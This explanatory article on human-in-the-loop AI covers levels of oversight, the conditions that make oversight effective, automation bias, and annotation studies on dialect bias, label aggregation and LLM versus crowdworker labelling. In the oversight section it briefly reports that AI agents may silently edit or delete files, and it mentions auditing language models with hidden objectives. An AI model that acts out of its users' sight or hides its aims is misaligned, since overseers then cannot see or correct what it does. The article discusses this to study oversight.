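# Human-in-the-loop AI: annotation, interpretability for decision audits, and expert evaluation

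## What a person in the loop is meant to guarantee

A human in the loop is a person who must label, review or approve something before an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns from it or acts on it. Examples include a radiologist who signs each report that a program drafts, a student who labels thousands of online comments as abusive or harmless to train a filter, and a programmer whose coding assistant asks before it deletes a file. The term comes from engineering, where a control loop runs from measurement to correction and back. It now appears in company policies and in law (the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems), usually as an assurance that people still make the important decisions.

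### In, on and over the loop

A person *on* the loop has less control than a person in it, because the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that this is a difference in kind. They describe a person in the loop as a gate, since no decision comes out without that person's contribution, and a person on the loop as a switch, which can stop or divert decisions that otherwise come out by default. They place the border between levels 5 and 6 of an older scale of automation. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. The two dialog boxes might look nearly the same on a screen, but if the person is away, nothing happens at level 5 and the action goes through at level 6.

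A person can have different kinds of control over different functions of the same machine. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. The driver can influence the braking only in advance, by adjusting the settings that trigger it.

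Writers use *over* the loop in two ways. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's data protection commission (PDPC) treats it as a synonym for *on* the loop, and uses *out of* the loop for systems that no human can override. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reserves *over* the loop for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. This narrower sense is more useful because a manager who reads monthly error totals cannot stop any single decision. The 2026 work also describes the drawbacks of each position. Control in the loop is the strongest but slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions to review. A person on the loop has to stay vigilant. Review over the loop can handle any number of decisions, but reviewers discover harm to individuals late.

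Practice seems to be moving along this scale towards less direct human involvement. Nearly everyone interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as the current default, and many expected a move to a human on the loop as confidence grows. One interviewee, speaking of the energy industry, hoped to "incrementally release the human".

### Three places to stand

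*From Automation to Collaboration* (Samu, Seum and Islam, 2026), a survey of language systems, lists the stages at which people are involved in an AI system: data construction, model optimisation, evaluation and monitoring after release. This section groups them into three, according to what a person can guarantee at each.

Before training, people label examples or say which of two answers they prefer. A wrong label causes harm only through the model that learns from it, in later cases that resemble the mislabelled one.

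Checking a model means auditing it or evaluating its answers. If the model must pass the check before release, the checker can block the release. If the check covers decisions already made, it can change only later ones. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a check of this second kind, in which tutors read records of students' chats with an AI and give feedback on its answers.

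At the moment of decision, a person approves or rejects a single output, such as a scan, a loan, or a command. An error affects only one case, but cases keep arriving and the person has to be right about each one.

### Four conditions, and how each fails

An approval gate guarantees that a person acted, but not that they thought about the decision. Baum and Laux conclude that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but oversees nothing. People actually want assurance that the person in the loop can see the error, has time to look, is able to judge, and has the power to change the outcome.

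Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, arrive at a similar list by asking what a person needs in order to avert a risk. The person must have an action available that would avert it (causal power), know of the risk and the action (epistemic access), be able to decide on the action and follow through (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions). It helps to split knowledge into seeing and judging because the remedies differ. A better display can show a person the relevant fact, but the person needs training or experience to understand what it means. Time should also be listed separately. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, count it among the organisational factors, meaning that an employer grants or withholds it. What follows assumes good intentions, although that assumption is not always safe.

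Each condition can fail while the other three hold.

- **Sight.** Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps, may edit or delete files silently. A competent user with a free afternoon and a stop button cannot object to a deletion that never appears on the screen.
- **Time.** Grab, a ride-hailing company that the PDPC uses as an illustration, makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. At ten seconds each, checking them all would occupy over 830 people working without a pause. Grab left people out of that loop, partly because a poor allocation seldom endangers anyone.
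- **Judgement.** Mitchell and colleagues mention the experienced developer who has an agent write code in an unfamiliar programming language. The code is there to read and the developer may reject it, but has little basis for doing so.
- **Power.** Sterz and colleagues give the examples of a stop button that does not work and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements leave people with the responsibility for preventing harm and without the means.

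The conditions also conflict with each other. An agent's full record includes its written reasoning, the tools it chose and the instructions it passed to them. Showing all of this to users lets them see more of what the agent did, but reading it takes up their time.

### From remote control to data labels

The arrangement is older than machine learning and began as a way around a communications delay. In the 1960s, engineers wanted to handle objects on the Moon from Earth, but a radio signal takes about two and a half seconds for the round trip. An operator who steered a distant arm directly had to move it a little, wait for the picture, and move it again. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, proposed having a computer at the far end make limited decisions under supervision from Earth. Sheridan later recalled in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*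 that the scheme had advantages even without a delay, since a machine on the spot could react to a slipping object sooner than a distant person could.

The idea spread to undersea vehicles, power stations and aircraft. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, "supervisory control" had come to mean starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that a computer otherwise ran. The workshop's members admitted they were novices at designing such systems. They also pointed out that supervisory control relieves people of manual work but depends on their decisions, so it is still vulnerable to their errors.

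*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had already explained why this division of labour undermines itself. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the automated ones and take over when they fail.

Drawing on vigilance studies, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since they can copy out readings without taking them in. Automatic controls may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled.

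People also do badly when they have to take over from an automated system. Manual skills fade without use, and operators learn how a plant behaves by running it. Operators of manual plants would arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone called to an emergency doesn't have that time. In an emergency, the process also behaves strangely and demands more skill than usual.

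The operator is also expected to check the computer's individual decisions, which Bainbridge called an "impossible task". The plant uses a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether they look acceptable. If the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough, it is also hard to say on what grounds the operator should overrule it.

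Bainbridge's operator therefore reliably keeps only one of the four conditions, power. The paper suggests remedies, including a period of hands-on control in every shift, simulator practice, and computers that make decisions by methods and at a pace people can follow, even if that makes them less efficient. But the need for these remedies grows as the machine improves. The most successful systems, which rarely need the operator to intervene, may require the most operator training.

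The paper reasons from industrial practice and other people's experiments, and its setting is the control room. Annotators and reviewers who handle case after case get plenty of practice, so their skills need not fade. The problem of judging a machine that outperforms the judge applies to them more directly. Mitchell and colleagues extend the whole argument to AI agents, contending that long use erodes the skills people need to oversee them. They make this case in a position paper and call the evidence for agents "emerging".

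Machine learning brought people in for another reason, to supply the example answers that models learn to imitate. In active learning, the model selects the examples it predicts with least confidence, and a person labels them. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) describes how work on this method treated people as "data-labeling oracles". The term suggests that labelers never tire or disagree with one another. They also aren't in charge, because the algorithm chooses what they label. Natarajan and colleagues propose keeping "human in the loop" for systems like this, in which the AI runs the process, and using "AI in the loop" for cases such as a physician consulting a program and then deciding.

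The term "human in the loop" commonly covers three roles. The human is expected to prevent accidents in aviation, authorise the use of force in the debate on autonomous weapons, and provide training data in machine learning. Mitchell and colleagues observe that users of AI agents now have all three roles at once, because they are expected to prevent accidents and authorise consequential actions, and their responses may also serve as training data.

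### Counting errors and agreement

If people's labels are the correct answers, a model is wrong whenever it disagrees with them. Two rates measure these errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are abusive, and a filter flags 80 of the abusive comments and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Its *false negative rate*, the share of abusive comments it misses, is 20 of 100, or 20%. Its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless comments it flags, is 45 of 900, or 5%. Medical studies usually report the complements of these rates, which here are a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%.

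The filter wrongly flags only 5% of harmless comments, but these make up 45 of its 125 flags, or 36%, because harmless comments are so much more common than abusive ones. Overall accuracy is also misleading, since the filter scores 93.5% and one that never flagged anything would score 90%. Which type of error matters more depends on who bears it. Suade Labs, a maker of regulatory software that also appears in the PDPC's framework, generally tuned its model to prefer false positives, then learned that some customers wanted the opposite.

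Both rates presuppose a right answer. Where the answer is itself somebody's opinion, researchers ask how far annotators agree, and correct for the agreement that chance alone would produce. For two annotators the usual measure is *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people label 100 comments. They agree that 10 are abusive and 80 are harmless, and they disagree on the other 10, with each person calling five of those abusive. Observed agreement is 0.90. Each annotator labelled 15% of the comments abusive, so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree on 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745 of them. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. If each annotator had called half of the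 comments abusive, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, also handles more than two annotators and missing labels.

Kappa measures consistency and nothing else. Two annotators with the same prejudice will agree very well.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, as Computer Weekly reported in January 2026, describes it as over-trusting a system that has performed reliably in the past. The habit is hard to break because following such a system usually gives the right answer. If a system errs in 10 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who approves everything is right 990 times but misses all 10 errors, a false negative rate of 100% for error detection.

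Automation bias results in *undercorrection*, the acceptance of wrong suggestions. People can also reject right suggestions, which is called *overcorrection*. Sterz and colleagues connect it with too little trust in the system or too much confidence in oneself. Automation bias makes any guarantee difficult because it isn't visible in how the oversight is set up. A qualified person may not look at the evidence even when it is on the screen, they have time to read it, and their veto counts.

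### The cases

The ten cases below cover all three places, and each has a published record of how it works. Three concern labels, which cover offensive tweets, German TikTok videos, and the preferences that shape a chatbot's manner. Three concern the explanation and review of a refused loan, a credit score, and language models with hidden objectives. In three more, experts test or correct an AI, mostly in medicine, and in the last, people approve the actions of AI agents. For each case, we ask which of the four conditions the person has and whether they still hold when the queue grows from ten items to ten thousand.

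## Labelling offensive tweets: telling annotators about dialect

Social media companies filter posts automatically because there are too many for people to read, and the filters learn from examples that people have labelled. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examines how people label posts in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans but not unique to them. Some words that outsiders hear as insults or swearing are ordinary in AAE. Perspective, a toxicity filter from Google's parent company Alphabet, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of the dialect take no offence at either.

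Sap and colleagues studied two collections of tweets that were widely used to train filters. Davidson and colleagues published one in 2017, for which at least three crowdworkers labelled each of 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive, or neither. The other, by Founta and colleagues, had almost 100,000 tweets, with five workers for each. To estimate dialect, Sap and colleagues used a program trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data to associate words with ethnic groups.

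The more likely a tweet was to be in AAE, the more likely annotators were to call it offensive. In the Davidson collection, the correlation was 0.42 for "offensive" but close to zero for the more severe label, "hate speech". In the Founta collection, it was 0.35 for "abusive". No single word explained the pattern, since almost all the correlations remained when the researchers left out tweets containing any one term.

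These correlations do not prove that the annotators were wrong. Davidson and colleagues had found their tweets by searching for terms from a database of hate speech. Such a search picks up AAE tweets containing those terms, whether or not the writers meant harm, and leaves out most everyday tweets in the dialect.

### From labels to a filter

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that the Davidson annotators had not labelled offensive, the Davidson classifier flagged 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive and 9.0% of those in White-aligned English, meaning tweets whose words the dialect program associated with White users. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on AAE, at 94.3% against 87.5%.

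Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) found the reason in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, when they split the same data in the same way. Annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the test set as toxic. A filter that flagged every AAE tweet would have matched 97% of those labels, and only the other 49 tweets could have produced false alarms. If the 46.3% rests on about that many tweets, a rough 95% interval runs from 32% to 60%, which is imprecise but still far above 9%.

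The true rate may be higher. If annotators wrongly labelled some harmless AAE tweets as offensive, the test counts the filter as correct whenever it repeats their mistake.

Larger samples support the finding. Sap and colleagues ran the Davidson classifier on a corpus of 56 million tweets and found that it labelled AAE tweets offensive about twice as often as White-aligned ones. They also ran it on tweets from survey participants who had stated their own race, so this comparison didn't depend on the dialect program. The classifier labelled Black participants' tweets offensive 1.5 times as often as White participants' tweets. Nobody had labelled either corpus for offence, so the researchers had to assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. They acknowledged this in a footnote, adding that checking the assumption would take a deep understanding of social norms.

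Xia and colleagues tried to fix the model rather than the labels. They trained a second network to predict a tweet's dialect from the filter's internal representation of the tweet, and trained the filter to classify tweets while keeping those predictions no better than chance. On the Founta data, the false-alarm rate for AAE tweets fell from 20.9% to 17.7%. On the Davidson data it rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, which Xia and colleagues attributed to the small number of harmless AAE examples.

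Filters still have trouble telling harmful uses of a word from harmless ones. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages on harmful and harmless messages that look alike, such as a slur used as an attack and the same slur used in solidarity. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system distinguished the two less well than an individual native speaker did. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that the reward models used to train chatbots also tend to mark down texts in African American English. These models score a chatbot's answers during training and learn from preference labels, which a later section covers.

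### The priming experiment

The annotators lacked sight, in the previous section's sense, because they could read the tweet but did not know who was speaking or in what dialect. Sap and colleagues tested what happens when annotators get that information. They drew 1,351 tweets from the two collections and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge them. Each tweet received five annotations in each of three conditions, and no worker took part in more than one condition.

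- **Control** (110 workers): the tweet alone.
- **Dialect priming** (143 workers): the tweet, with a note that an AI system thought it was in African American English, and instructions to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race.
- **Race priming** (81 workers): the tweet, introduced as the work of a user who was "likely Black/African American".

Workers said whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The researchers scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. For AAE tweets, the mean for "offensive to anyone" was 0.55 in the control group and 0.44 in both primed groups. The share of "yes" answers fell from 42.5% to 33.1% with dialect priming and to 30.1% with race priming. On the personal question, the mean fell from 0.33 to 0.25 with race priming, while the smaller drop with dialect priming was not statistically significant.

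Because a program estimates the dialect, this remedy can be applied to a hundred thousand tweets almost as easily as to a thousand. But annotators then rely on another automated suggestion, which makes automation bias possible. The interface let workers tick a box if the AI's guess looked wrong, but this helps only if they can recognize a wrong guess.

### Fewer offence labels, or better ones?

Priming made people less likely to call AAE tweets offensive. The experiment had no independent record of which tweets were offensive, so it could not show whether the new labels were more accurate.

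Suppose that 30 of 100 tweets are offensive, and that unprimed annotators flag 55, including all 30. After priming, they flag 44. If the 11 tweets they dropped were harmless, false alarms have fallen from 25 to 14 and the annotators still catch every offensive tweet. If the 11 were offensive, the annotators still raise 25 false alarms and now miss 11 offensive tweets. The average is 0.44 in both cases. Distinguishing them requires comparing the primed labels with a trusted judgement of each tweet, most naturally by speakers of the dialect, and counting both kinds of error.

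The instructions told primed workers that certain words "are considered harmless" in African American English, or when Black people say them, and gave examples. They also warned that workers might face a limit on future tasks if their answers were very different from what the researchers were looking for. Some of the drop may therefore have come from workers following a rule they had just read instead of judging each tweet afresh. Sap and colleagues also mention that people may change their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

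About 75% of the workers described themselves as White. The experiment therefore shows that a mostly White workforce labels AAE differently after a briefing, but it provides little evidence about whether the workers' labels now match those of AAE speakers.

There is still a good case for briefing annotators. The briefing was accurate, since linguists had documented the harmless uses of these words long before. An annotator who knows about these uses will probably give a better label to a tweet that seems offensive only because it contains such a word. The case is weaker when the tweet also attacks somebody. Later work has sometimes ignored this distinction. Xia and colleagues wrote that AAE comments labelled abusive are "assumed to be incorrectly labelled", and gave the priming result as the reason.

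Sap and colleagues also did not train a classifier on the primed labels, so the experiment does not show how much training on them would narrow the gap between 46.3% and 9.0%.

### What annotators believe

If the labels depend on who does the labelling, one response is to hire different people. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured which differences between annotators matter. In one study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts and answered questions about their attitudes. In another, 173 people rated 571 posts, with two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black participants rating each post.

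Annotators' beliefs mattered most when they rated posts that expressed prejudice against Black people. Annotators who scored higher on a standard scale of racist beliefs tended to rate these posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. A filter trained on labels from high-scoring annotators would let racist posts through.

For posts in AAE, the associations were much weaker. In the study of 15 posts, the correlation between racist beliefs and rating AAE posts as racist was only 0.09. In the study of 571 posts, conservative annotators rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberal ones did. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, White and Black annotators did not differ detectably in how offensive they found the AAE posts, so recruiting more Black annotators might change these labels less than one would hope. However, the 15-post study contained just five AAE posts,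 all chosen to be free of swearing, and the 2019 experiment suggested that the problem lay with disputed words of that kind.

The same researchers checked whose views Perspective's scores resembled. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on the racist-beliefs scale and at 0.17 with the ratings of people who scored low. The difference just missed statistical significance, and the researchers called the analysis a pilot.

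### Combining labels: the Dawid-Skene method

Dataset builders ask several people to label each item because any one of them may be careless or mistaken. A majority vote is the simplest way to combine their labels, but it gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a method that estimates each annotator's reliability from the labels themselves. They developed it for recorded answers from patients, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes it as a workhorse of crowdsourcing.

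If the right labels were known, it would be easy to see how reliable each annotator is, and if the reliabilities were known, it would be easier to infer the right labels. The method starts from a guess and alternates between the two. *DAiSEE* (2016), a set of video clips labelled for emotions such as boredom and confusion, used it in these steps:

1. Estimate the most likely label for each item from the annotators' answers.
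2. Compare each annotator's answers with those estimates to get the annotator's error rates.
3. Estimate the labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates are low enough or a set number of rounds is over.

Step 3 is an application of Bayes' rule. Let π be the share of tweets that are offensive, and let y₁, y₂ and so on be the annotators' answers for one tweet. Then

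P(offensive | answers) = π ∏ P(yⱼ | offensive) / [π ∏ P(yⱼ | offensive) + (1 − π) ∏ P(yⱼ | harmless)]

where ∏ means multiplying over all the annotators.

Suppose 30% of tweets are offensive. Annotator A is right 90% of the time, and B and C are right 60% of the time. A calls a tweet offensive, while B and C call it harmless.

- If the tweet is offensive, A is right and the other two are wrong: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0432.
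- If it is harmless, A is wrong and the other two are right: 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0252.

The probability that the tweet is offensive is 0.0432 / (0.0432 + 0.0252), or about 0.63, although the majority voted the other way. This is because A's answer multiplies the odds by nine, while B's and C's each divide them by only 1.5. In the next round the tweet counts as 63% offensive, which slightly raises the estimate of A's reliability and lowers the estimates for B and C.

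The example gives each annotator a single accuracy, but the full method gives each one a confusion matrix, a table with separate rates for missing offensive items and for flagging harmless ones. The separate rates help when people err mostly in one direction. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators who missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. With three labels per item, Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1% of the true labels and majority vote recovered 79.4%. Weighting votes by each annotator's overall reliability did no better than majority vote.

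### A bias that everyone shares

The multiplication in step 3 is valid only if annotators make their mistakes independently. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) gives this as the method's key assumption. It means that, if the true label is known, one annotator's answer doesn't help predict another's. This assumption fails when annotators all misread the same dialect.

If three annotators, each with an estimated accuracy of 90%, all call a harmless AAE tweet offensive because of one word, the method compares 0.3 × 0.9³ = 0.2187 with 0.7 × 0.1³ = 0.0007 and concludes that the tweet is offensive with a probability of 99.7%. But if all three would call any tweet containing that word offensive, harmless or not, their answers provide no evidence and the probability should have stayed at 30%.

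Further rounds do not correct the mistake, because step 2 checks the annotators against labels that they produced themselves. Annotators who share the bias therefore look accurate, while a lone annotator who understands the dialect and calls the tweet harmless looks unreliable and loses influence over other tweets as well. No calculation on the labels alone can distinguish a collection in which 97% of AAE tweets are truly offensive from one in which many are harmless but everyone misreads them, because both can contain exactly the same labels.

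Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove a general version of this point. When a shared bias persists, a method that treats judgements as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label as judgements accumulate. Repeating a check does not help if it would give the same result whether the label was right or merely popular, so a different source of evidence is needed. Priming can provide one because it changes what annotators know before they answer, but a panel of language models may not. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 51 items on which all nine model judges were wrong, which is a reason for caution about replacing annotators with models, the subject of the next section.

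The method also fails when only a majority shares the view. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in another, with five labels per item. On some items the two groups held different opinions, each correct for its own members. As the share of these items rose, Dawid-Skene and majority vote still recovered the larger group's opinion but recovered less and less of the smaller group's. With random assignment, the smaller group is the majority of an item's five annotators only about 6% of the time.

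Ivey and colleagues' method estimates a separate right answer for each group, and it recovered most of both groups' opinions. It requires a group label for every annotator and assumes that members of a group disagree only when someone answers carelessly.

### Keeping the disagreement

Other researchers have stopped trying to find one right answer. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, traces a shift from treating disagreement among annotators as noise to treating it as something a model should predict.

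A *soft label* keeps the proportions of the annotators' votes. If two of three annotators call a post hateful and one calls it merely offensive, the model trains towards 67% hateful and 33% offensive, whereas a majority label would be 100% hateful. A soft label records how much people disagreed but not who disagreed with whom. Models of individual annotators keep both. They usually have one shared network that reads the text and a separate output for each annotator that predicts that person's answer. *Jury learning* extends this by letting whoever runs the system choose explicitly whose judgement counts. They select a panel of modelled annotators with a stated mix of backgrounds, and the panel's predicted votes decide the case.

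A dataset that keeps every annotator's answer also includes careless ones. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time. They also caution against predicting a person's answers from the group they belong to, since one can often infer little about an individual from group identity.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained three models on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hateful, offensive or normal. Annotators had disagreed on nearly half of the training posts. The model trained on majority labels was right on 80% of the test posts where annotators agreed and 58% of those where they disagreed. Training on soft labels instead made almost no difference. The model that represented annotators individually was right on 83% of agreed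 posts and 55% of disputed ones.

Accuracy is an awkward measure here because it needs one right answer per post, and the right answer for disputed posts is uncertain. Muhumuza and colleagues also averaged the individual predictions before scoring them, which can hide a minority view that the model had learned. The clearest benefit of modelling individuals was lower confidence in wrong predictions. When the models erred on posts that annotators had split between "hateful" and "offensive", the model of individuals had an average confidence of 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the majority-label model.

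In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of each dialect judge whether its comments were sexist. The three disagreed on 34% of comments. One Moroccan annotator called 33% of comments sexist and another 55%, although all nine annotators scored above 95% on clear test cases. Using native speakers can prevent misreadings of a dialect, but native speakers still disagree about what is offensive. Training on soft labels brought the models closer to the annotators on disputed comments but took them further away on unanimous ones.

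Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms for predicting individual annotators' labels on 46 datasets, including the ratings from *Annotators with Attitudes*. The algorithms predicted people who usually agreed with others more accurately than people who often dissented. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error rose by about 2.5% of the squared width of the rating scale. The number of labels a person had contributed made no significant difference. This is a correlation, so it does not show what would happen if a dissenter labelled more items, but it gives little reason to expect extra labels alone to solve the problem.

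Muhumuza and colleagues suggest using a model's uncertainty to send contested posts to human reviewers. People would then review the posts where their judgement matters most, and the queue would be short enough to give them time to do it. This depends on the model's uncertainty identifying the contested posts, but in Bazaid and Zubiaga's tests, neither soft labels nor models of individual annotators identified contested comments reliably.

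## Language models as annotators: the German TikTok experiment

Active learning cuts the cost of labelling by asking people to label only the examples a model is least sure of, since those labels should improve it most. But a language model can now label an entire collection for a few dollars, so active learning can save less money. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on comments about immigrants under German political parties' TikTok videos.

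### How active learning works

Hakimi and colleagues ran the loop in these steps:

1. Start from a *seed set* of labelled examples, here 30 comments.
2. Train a classifier on the labelled comments.
3. Have the classifier estimate how likely each unlabelled comment is to be hostile to immigrants, and score each comment by how uncertain the estimate is.
4. Ask a person to label the 50 comments with the highest scores.
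5. Retrain the classifier from scratch and return to step 3. After ten rounds it has up to 530 labels.

The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log₂ p(c | x)

Here p(c | x) is the classifier's probability that comment x belongs to class c, and the sum runs over both classes. Suppose the classifier gives comment A a 95% chance of being hostile and comment B a 55% chance. A's entropy is −(0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05), or 0.29 bits. B's is 0.99 bits, close to the maximum of 1, so the person labels B. If the classifier is wrong about A, this loop is unlikely to reveal the error.

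Hakimi and colleagues tried three other selection strategies. BALD runs the classifier ten times with random parts of the network switched off and selects comments whose predictions differ between runs. Core-Set selects comments unlike those already labelled, regardless of the classifier's predictions. BADGE selects comments whose labels the classifier is uncertain about and that differ from each other.

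A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, however well the algorithm selects the items to label. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested questions that yield more. When simulated annotators ranked four words by sentiment and marked where the positive ones ended, a classifier reached 75% accuracy after 191 questions, compared with 1,310 when they labelled one word at a time. Real people took about 17 seconds to rank and 4 to label, so ranking saves proportionally less time than it saves questions. Choosing the type of question by the information it yields per second still cut the estimated time by more than 57%.

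### The experiment

The researchers collected comments from the official accounts of six parties, posted between January 2024 and September 2025. They removed duplicates, empty comments and comments in other languages, which left 277,902 German comments. They then used a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to pick out the 25,974 about immigration.

Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of these comments. Of those, 1,200 received three or six labels each, and the majority label became the *gold* label, treated as the correct answer in testing. The other 3,800 received one label each and served as training data. Two language models, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI and Qwen3.5, labelled the whole pool. Qwen3.5's weights are public, and the researchers ran it on their own machines.

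Hakimi and colleagues then used the labels to train small classifiers, which are cheaper to run on millions of comments than a large model. They compared seven labelling conditions on four *encoders*, pretrained networks that turn text into numbers for a classifier, and repeated each run with ten random seeds. The table gives scores for two of the encoders, with GPT-5.2 as the model annotator and entropy as the active-learning strategy.

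| Labels used for training | Number | Cost | ModernGBERT | german-bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, active learning | 530 | $44 | 0.703 | 0.714 |
| Human, random sample | 530 | $44 | 0.677 | 0.695 |
| Model, active learning | 530 | $0.57 | 0.714 | 0.713 |
| Model, random sample | 530 | $0.57 | 0.699 | 0.713 |
| Human, all training comments | 3,800 | $316 | 0.726 | 0.740 |
| Model, same comments | 3,800 | $4.10 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
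| Model, whole pool except test comments | 24,774 | $28 | 0.771 | 0.718 |

The score is macro-F1. The F1 for hostile comments combines the share of a filter's flags that are correct with the share of hostile comments it catches. Macro-F1 averages this with the F1 for harmless comments, so a filter cannot score well by ignoring the rarer class.

On three of the four encoders, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels for the whole pool scored 0.024 to 0.045 higher than those trained on the 3,800 human labels. On german-bert, the human labels gave the better classifier. Qwen3.5's labels for the whole pool did about as well as the human ones. When GPT-5.2 and the crowdworkers labeled the same 3,800 comments, the resulting classifiers scored almost the same on every encoder except ModernGBERT, which means that much of GPT-5.2's advantage came from labeling more comments.

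"Better" here means closer to the majority label from a few crowdworkers. An expert who relabelled 120 test comments without seeing the crowdworkers' labels agreed with the majority on 88% of them, which suggests the standard is reasonable. The ranking also held when the researchers replaced majority labels with soft ones, including Dawid-Skene estimates. However, these results cover only one task in one language.

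The human training labels were also a fairly weak baseline. Each label came from a single worker, and in the main round one worker called 37% of comments hostile while three others called 16 or 17% hostile. A classifier trained on these labels has to learn from several standards at once.

The cost gap also needs adjusting. Hakimi and colleagues divided the total bill of $416 evenly among 5,000 comments to get $316 for the training labels. But the test comments took several judgements each, and dividing the bill by judgement puts the training labels at about $194 and the test set at about $222. The model's training labels still cost about a seventh as much as the human ones. But a project that uses them also needs a test set, so its total bill would fall from $416 to about $250.

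### Active learning against random sampling

No active-learning strategy reliably beat labelling comments at random. With human labels, entropy averaged 0.658 over the ten rounds and four encoders, and random sampling averaged 0.647. Entropy did at least as well as random sampling in 10 of the 12 combinations of encoder and label source, though the margin was usually very small. Core-Set did worse than random sampling in all 12.

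Llama's filtering probably explains much of this. Most comments in a raw collection have nothing to do with immigration, so labelling a random sample wastes effort, but the filter had already removed those comments. Active learning might therefore still help in an unfiltered pool. The researchers also simulated the querying by collecting all the labels first and revealing them on request, so the experiment could not measure how people's judgements change when they see one hard case after another.

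Other studies have had more success with the method. *From Human Annotation to Automation* (2025) found that active learning reduced the number of labels needed to classify sentiment in Arabic. On one dataset, classifiers reached about 82% accuracy with either 650 labels from a language model or 750 from people. *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026) combined labels from several small language models during active learning and reported performance comparable to human annotation.

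### One question or two

In a first pilot, ten crowdworkers answered one question about each comment, whether it was anti-immigrant. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was only 0.175. They disagreed about where criticism of a policy becomes an attack on a group.

In the main study, workers first said whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes. For example, all six workers agreed that "the AfD is against criminal Ukrainians" (the AfD is a far-right party) referred to immigrants, but they split four to two on whether it portrayed them negatively.

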